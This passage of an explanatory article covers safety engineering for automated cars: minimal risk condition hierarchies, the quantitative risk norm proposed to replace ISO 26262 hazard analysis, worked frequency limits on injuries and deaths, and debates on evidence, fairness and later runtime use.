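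Stopping in the lane may be acceptable on a quiet street, but on a motorway it puts the car's occupants at risk from the traffic behind. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström et al., 2021), which Johansson co-wrote, therefore proposes hierarchies of minimal risk conditions (MRCs). It treats the MRC as a means of keeping the system inside its operational design domain (ODD), and proposes several kinds because a system can lose its abilities in many ways.

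For example, a truck that has lost one of several rear sensors might still drive slowly to a depot. If it has lost most of its forward view, it might only be able to reach the hard shoulder, and if its steering is failing, it may have to stop in its lane. If designers specified a single minimal risk condition, such as always stopping in the lane, the truck would take an unnecessary risk after a minor fault, while if they always required a depot, it could not get there after a serious one. A hierarchy lets the truck choose the safest stop it can still reach, but designers then have to show in the safety case that it chooses correctly with damaged equipment.

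The proposal was probably not the first of its kind. According to a post published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), its author had suggested a hierarchy "years ago" to make the standard definition of an MRC less ambiguous.

In their 2025 safety argument, Gyllenhammar and colleagues make staying inside the ODD one of nine main goals, and rely on the strategies from 2020 and the MRC to meet it. They also extend the link between use cases and the ODD, so that engineers check the models of traffic and human behaviour behind the car's decisions against the same ODD, and recheck them whenever the ODD changes.

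The MISRA consortium, a vehicle-industry group, has a broader proposal, in which Monkhouse, Price and colleagues organise the safety argument around whether the automated function is active and whether the car is inside its ODD. Engineers who follow this scheme must make an explicit safety argument for a car that is already outside its ODD, a case they could easily neglect if they relied on the exit strategies alone.

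Gyllenhammar and colleagues accept that conditions may change faster than the system can predict, and that it then has to recognise quickly that it is outside its operational design domain and react. They expect this risk to fall as evidence from testing and operation accumulates, but say that some will always remain.

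## Setting numerical limits on accidents

An automated car will sometimes hurt someone no matter how carefully it drives, so its makers need to know what frequency of harm is too high. In 2020 Johansson and six colleagues proposed starting the safety analysis with that question. Under their quantitative risk norm (QRN), engineers first set a maximum frequency for each degree of harm, from frightening near misses to deaths. They then write safety goals that keep the car within those limits. The method would replace the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of ISO 26262.

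### Four objections to standard hazard analysis

Warg and colleagues kept the aim of a HARA, which is to produce a complete set of safety goals, but they had four objections to the standard's method for doing so when no human is driving.

The most basic problem is the list of situations, which had already caused difficulty in the group's earlier iterative method. An automated driving system (ADS) has to drive safely from A to B, and unless its operational design domain (ODD) is very narrow, the list is practically endless.

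The second is that exposure ratings depend on the system's own driving, so the analysts would have to assume how the car will drive to write the requirements for how it should drive.

The third objection is that analysts can no longer judge a fault separately from the driving, because the danger it poses depends on a driving style that the designers choose. Suppose a fault leaves a car able to brake at only 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is a hazard with a human driver, who may approach a pedestrian at speed expecting to be able to brake much harder. An ADS that takes the fault into account can slow down early and leave more room. If its designers have also set it to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it will very rarely need much more than 4. From 50 km/h, a car takes 32 metres to stop at 3 m/s² and 24 metres at 4 m/s², so a car that plans its stops at the gentler rate could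 still stop 8 metres sooner if it had to.

Finally, a HARA uses one frequency for each condition, regardless of place or season. Snow is common in January and absent in July, and people run across some streets far more often than others. A car designed around one fixed figure may be too cautious most of the time, whereas an ADS could use data for its current location and season.

Warg and colleagues also considered writing safety goals as driving rules, such as never exceeding the speed limit. They rejected this approach because it would be hard to show that the rules were complete, or that a car obeying them would be safe.

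### From outcomes to safety goals

Engineers who use the risk norm first divide outcomes into consequence classes, each with its own frequency limit. In the authors' illustration, three classes cover injuries and deaths, and three cover what they call quality, such as a dented bumper or a cyclist who has to brake hard because the car drove carelessly. The limits apply to the whole safety case, wherever and whenever people use the car within its ODD. The authors do not propose any actual limits.

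The engineers then sort every conceivable collision and near miss into exactly one incident type. They define most types by what the car hits and how fast, or by how closely and how fast it passes. The types must also cover crashes that the car causes between other people, for example by making another driver swerve. The authors guess that engineers can treat a crash with several parties as a sum of two-party crashes.

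How finely to divide incidents into types depends on what is known about injuries and what the car can do. A boundary at 10 km/h may be useful if severe injuries become much more likely above that speed, but separating collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h would probably be pointless. A separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia would also be useless, because the car's sensors cannot recognise them.

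Each incident type produces one safety goal, such as keeping collisions with pedestrians at under 10 km/h below a stated frequency. To choose these frequencies, engineers have to estimate how the incidents of each type divide among the consequence classes. For every class *j*, the contributions of all *n* incident types must then satisfy

f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j)

where f(j,k) is how often incidents of type *k* lead to an outcome in class *j*, and F(j) is the limit for that class.

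In an example with invented figures, the limits per million hours of driving are 10 light injuries, 2 moderate injuries and 0.1 deaths. The example includes only collisions with pedestrians. Of the slow collisions, 70% cause a light injury and 30% a moderate one. Faster collisions happen 0.8 times per million hours, and 40% of them cause a light injury, 50% a moderate one and 10% a death.

| Consequence class | Limit | From 0.8 faster collisions | Total with 8 slow collisions | Total with 5 slow collisions |
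|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light injury | 10 | 0.32 | 5.92 | 3.82 |
| Moderate injury | 2 | 0.40 | 2.80 | 1.90 |
| Death | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The 8 slow collisions alone cause 2.4 moderate injuries, which is over the limit, so preventing the faster collisions would not be enough. If the designers can reduce the slow collisions to 5, the car meets every limit. Alternatively, if they halved the faster collisions to 0.4, they could allow almost 6 slow ones.

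The same budget covers every cause, so a broken wire, a programming mistake and a camera dazzled by the sun count equally if they lead to the same collision. Engineers currently use ISO 26262 for malfunctions and a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise even when everything works as specified. Warg and colleagues wanted a single analysis for both. A manufacturer could also keep one norm for a whole range of vehicles, even if a truck and a small car used up the budget in different ways.

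### Who decides the numbers

Johansson had presented the idea to a wider audience in a talk in Munich on 19 February 2020, four months before the paper's presentation. According to *It's a numbers game* (2020), a report by the IEAI, the AI ethics institute that hosted him, he argued that driving can never be absolutely safe, so society must actively decide on the numbers. He said companies must design cars that are at least that safe, and must show that they are before putting them on the market. He did not accept bad luck or surrounding conditions as excuses for missing the agreed numbers, even though they may be unpredictable.

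This is stricter than the way people usually judge drivers. If a child runs out from between parked cars, a careful driver may be blameless, but a manufacturer can estimate how often children do this and has to count the resulting collisions. Chance is harder to deal with, because a car that meets the limit on average can still exceed it over a given period. The car in the example causes an average of 0.08 deaths per million hours, which is below the limit. Over 10 million hours, the limit would allow one death and the car would be expected to cause 0.8, but there is about a one in five chance that it would cause two or more. Regulators would have to decide how long to count before concluding that a company had broken its promise.

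Johansson wanted automated cars to have significantly fewer and less severe accidents than human drivers. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen explain why this is hard to turn into a number. They point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A car that drives only on good roads in fine weather could therefore have a lower death rate than the average driver without being safer than a person on the same roads. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found in 2018 that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

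*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses Swedish injury statistics for pedestrians and an estimate of the total hours driven to set a minimum average time between collisions at different impact speeds. It then works out how reliable the car has to be when a pedestrian appears. For example, if someone steps out once every 1,000 hours and the limit is one high-speed impact in 10 million hours, the car may hit at most one in 10,000 of those people at high speed.

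Some people will dislike setting such limits because, as Warg and colleagues admit, it essentially means saying how many people a company may kill and injure per hour of operation. They reply that existing standards already accept some deaths, but do so implicitly in their risk ratings, where weaknesses are easier to miss.

### Complete goals and missing evidence

The authors regard complete safety goals as a main benefit of the method. A HARA may produce no requirement for children on tricycles if engineers forget about them, but under the risk norm a collision with one still counts as a collision with a vulnerable road user. Gyllenhammar and colleagues, whose 2025 safety argument builds on the norm, note that engineers can add a category for "other" losses so that the list covers every loss.

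This makes the list complete by definition, but it doesn't ensure that the car is safe. If engineers never think of tricycles, they will not test whether the cameras recognise them, and the car could unexpectedly exceed its limit. Warg and colleagues accept that much of the complexity remains and that engineers still have to analyse situations, but at the design stage. At that stage, engineers also have to work out how hard the car must be able to brake and how quickly it must react to a fault, which a conventional safety goal might have specified. The risk norm is still an improvement because a forgotten situation no longer means a missing requirement, but the safety case now depends on proving that very rare events are rare enough.

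Test driving alone can hardly prove that a car meets such a limit. If the limit is 0.1 deaths per million hours, or one in 10 million hours, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car meets it. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would take eight years. A car with a true rate of 0.08 would meet the limit but would very probably have a fatal accident during the test, so the company would have to drive far longer.

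Koopman and Widen make the same point about safety targets in general, without discussing the risk norm by name. American drivers have about one fatal accident in 74 million miles, but when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies had each reported perhaps one to three million miles. The largest fleets have driven much further since, but frequent software updates make it unclear which miles count as evidence for the current version. Statistics on minor crashes build up sooner, though it is uncertain how well they predict deaths. A faulty update could also cause many severe crashes at once, which a forecast that assumes failures are independent would not account for.

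The division of incidents among consequence classes also needs evidence. If 40% of slow collisions caused moderate injuries instead of 30%, the car with 5 slow collisions would cause 2.4 moderate injuries and fail. Warg says that this division must be well substantiated, but that much data is available. However, most of the data comes from crashes with human drivers, and an ADS may hit people in different ways.

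Gyllenhammar and colleagues divide the problem of rare events into parts. Engineers don't need the automated car to collect data on how often people step into the road, and they can check crash statistics for dangers they have missed. They can then use simulations to estimate how the car would respond. The researchers concede that some rare events have not happened yet and that some risk will remain.

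Simulating rare events is also slow, since most runs end without an accident. In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025) tested a faster method, subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, it can first find runs in which two cars come close, then search similar runs for closer calls and finally injuries. The researchers applied it to a cruise control system with emergency braking and a limited view ahead, as other cars cut in front of it. They found injury probabilities comparable to those from ordinary random simulation with less than a thousandth of the samples. The accuracy of these probabilities still depends on how realistic the simulated cars, sensors and drivers are.

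Johansson and Koopman (2022) later proposed, in *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, that safety standards should use feedback from cars on the road to find out which engineering practices improve safety. They noted that some practices might turn out to be unnecessary. They assumed that the first release would already be safe, so the proposal is compatible with Johansson's demand in Munich for evidence before sale. Data from the road could then correct the estimates behind that evidence.

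### Who gets hurt, and how the car drives

A car can meet every limit and still distribute the harm unfairly. In the example, all 0.08 deaths could be of children. Koopman and Widen imagine that automated cars halve road deaths, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They doubt that society would accept this.

Warg and colleagues wrote that it would hardly be acceptable to assign all the permitted deaths to collisions with children because children were harder for the car to avoid. Their formula still allows this, because it adds up deaths without regard to who died. Engineers could make collisions with children a separate incident type with a strict limit. That is harder for groups the car cannot identify, because Warg and colleagues advise against distinctions that designers cannot turn into requirements. Koopman and Widen's list of vulnerable groups includes people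 with darker skin and people with restricted mobility. A manufacturer could test for unequal risk to such groups separately from the norm, since testers can check whether a car detects these people as reliably as others even if it does not classify them while driving.

A fleet of automated cars could meet its numerical limits and still drive negligently. In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, automated cars reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. A court would still look at the individual case, and a good overall record does not excuse a human driver who runs a red light and kills someone. Koopman and Widen want computer drivers to meet the same standard as well as reduce total harm.

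The risk norm would cover some of this behaviour. If a car ran a red light and a pedestrian had to jump back, the near miss would count against a quality limit, but running the light at an empty crossing would not. Warg and colleagues allow for driving rules in the design, provided the car also meets its frequency limits, and Gyllenhammar and colleagues say that engineers need to develop qualitative safety requirements alongside the numerical ones. Both groups in effect accept that the norm is not enough by itself. A manufacturer would also need a rule against running red lights, even where breaking it would not measurably increase the number of injuries.

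### Later use

In the original proposal, engineers use the norm while designing the car. Gyllenhammar, who worked at the software company Zenseact and at KTH, wanted the car itself to check whether it meets the norm while driving. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, describes a loop in which the car calculates how likely each harmful outcome is under its current plan, compares the results with the norm, and adjusts both its driving and its planned emergency response until the two are compatible.

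Their case study again has a jaywalker ahead of the automated car and another car behind it. How fast the automated car may drive while still meeting the norm depends on how hard it plans to brake. If nobody is behind, it can brake harder and avoid jaywalkers more effectively. If it has to brake gently for the people behind, it must drive more slowly, just as the wet road beside the parked vans made it slow from 37 to 31 km/h.

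Gyllenhammar and colleagues generalised this method in their 2026 framework, which sets limits on several levels of injury. With a limit on deaths alone, a car might choose a speed at which most pedestrians survive but many suffer serious injuries. The method still needs to be simplified so that a car can calculate it quickly enough on the road. The norm also featured in Gyllenhammar's doctoral thesis, according to SAFER's *Congratulations to Dr Magnus Gyllenhammar!* (2025). Gyllenhammar defended the thesis in March 2025, with Koopman as the opponent, the outside expert who questions the candidate.

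Some of the work on precautionary driving took place in SALIENCE4CAV, which SAFER's *SALIENCE4CAV* describes as a continuation of FUSE and ESPLANADE. RISE coordinated the project, which ran from 2021 to 2023 with partners including Zenseact, Veoneer and the mining equipment maker Epiroc. The partners wanted safety arguments that manufacturers could keep complete through frequent software updates. In Vinnova's *SALIENCE4CAV* (2024), the project's members report 15 publications and say they developed their methods mainly in theory, with simulations in some cases, so a manufacturer would still have to test the norm on a complete vehicle.

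BMW has gained regulatory approval with a partly numerical approach. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company combined statistical and qualitative methods for its first Level 3 system, which drives by itself but needs a human ready to take over. The framework covers faults, performance limits and gaps in the specification together, as the risk norm does, but it is not an application of the norm.

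ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification on the design and testing of automated driving systems, also suggests quantitative risk acceptance criteria, according to Gyllenhammar and colleagues. These are numerical limits on the risk a system may pose, and a risk norm is one way to write them. The guidance on methods is general to avoid being too restrictive, so a manufacturer could follow it without using the procedure of Warg and colleagues.

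Experts have not agreed on how strict the limits should be. In 2025 the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS announced a talk, *What is an acceptable risk?*, on a target of "effectively no fleet incidents". According to the announcement, numerical criteria typically cover only some of the properties that matter for safety.
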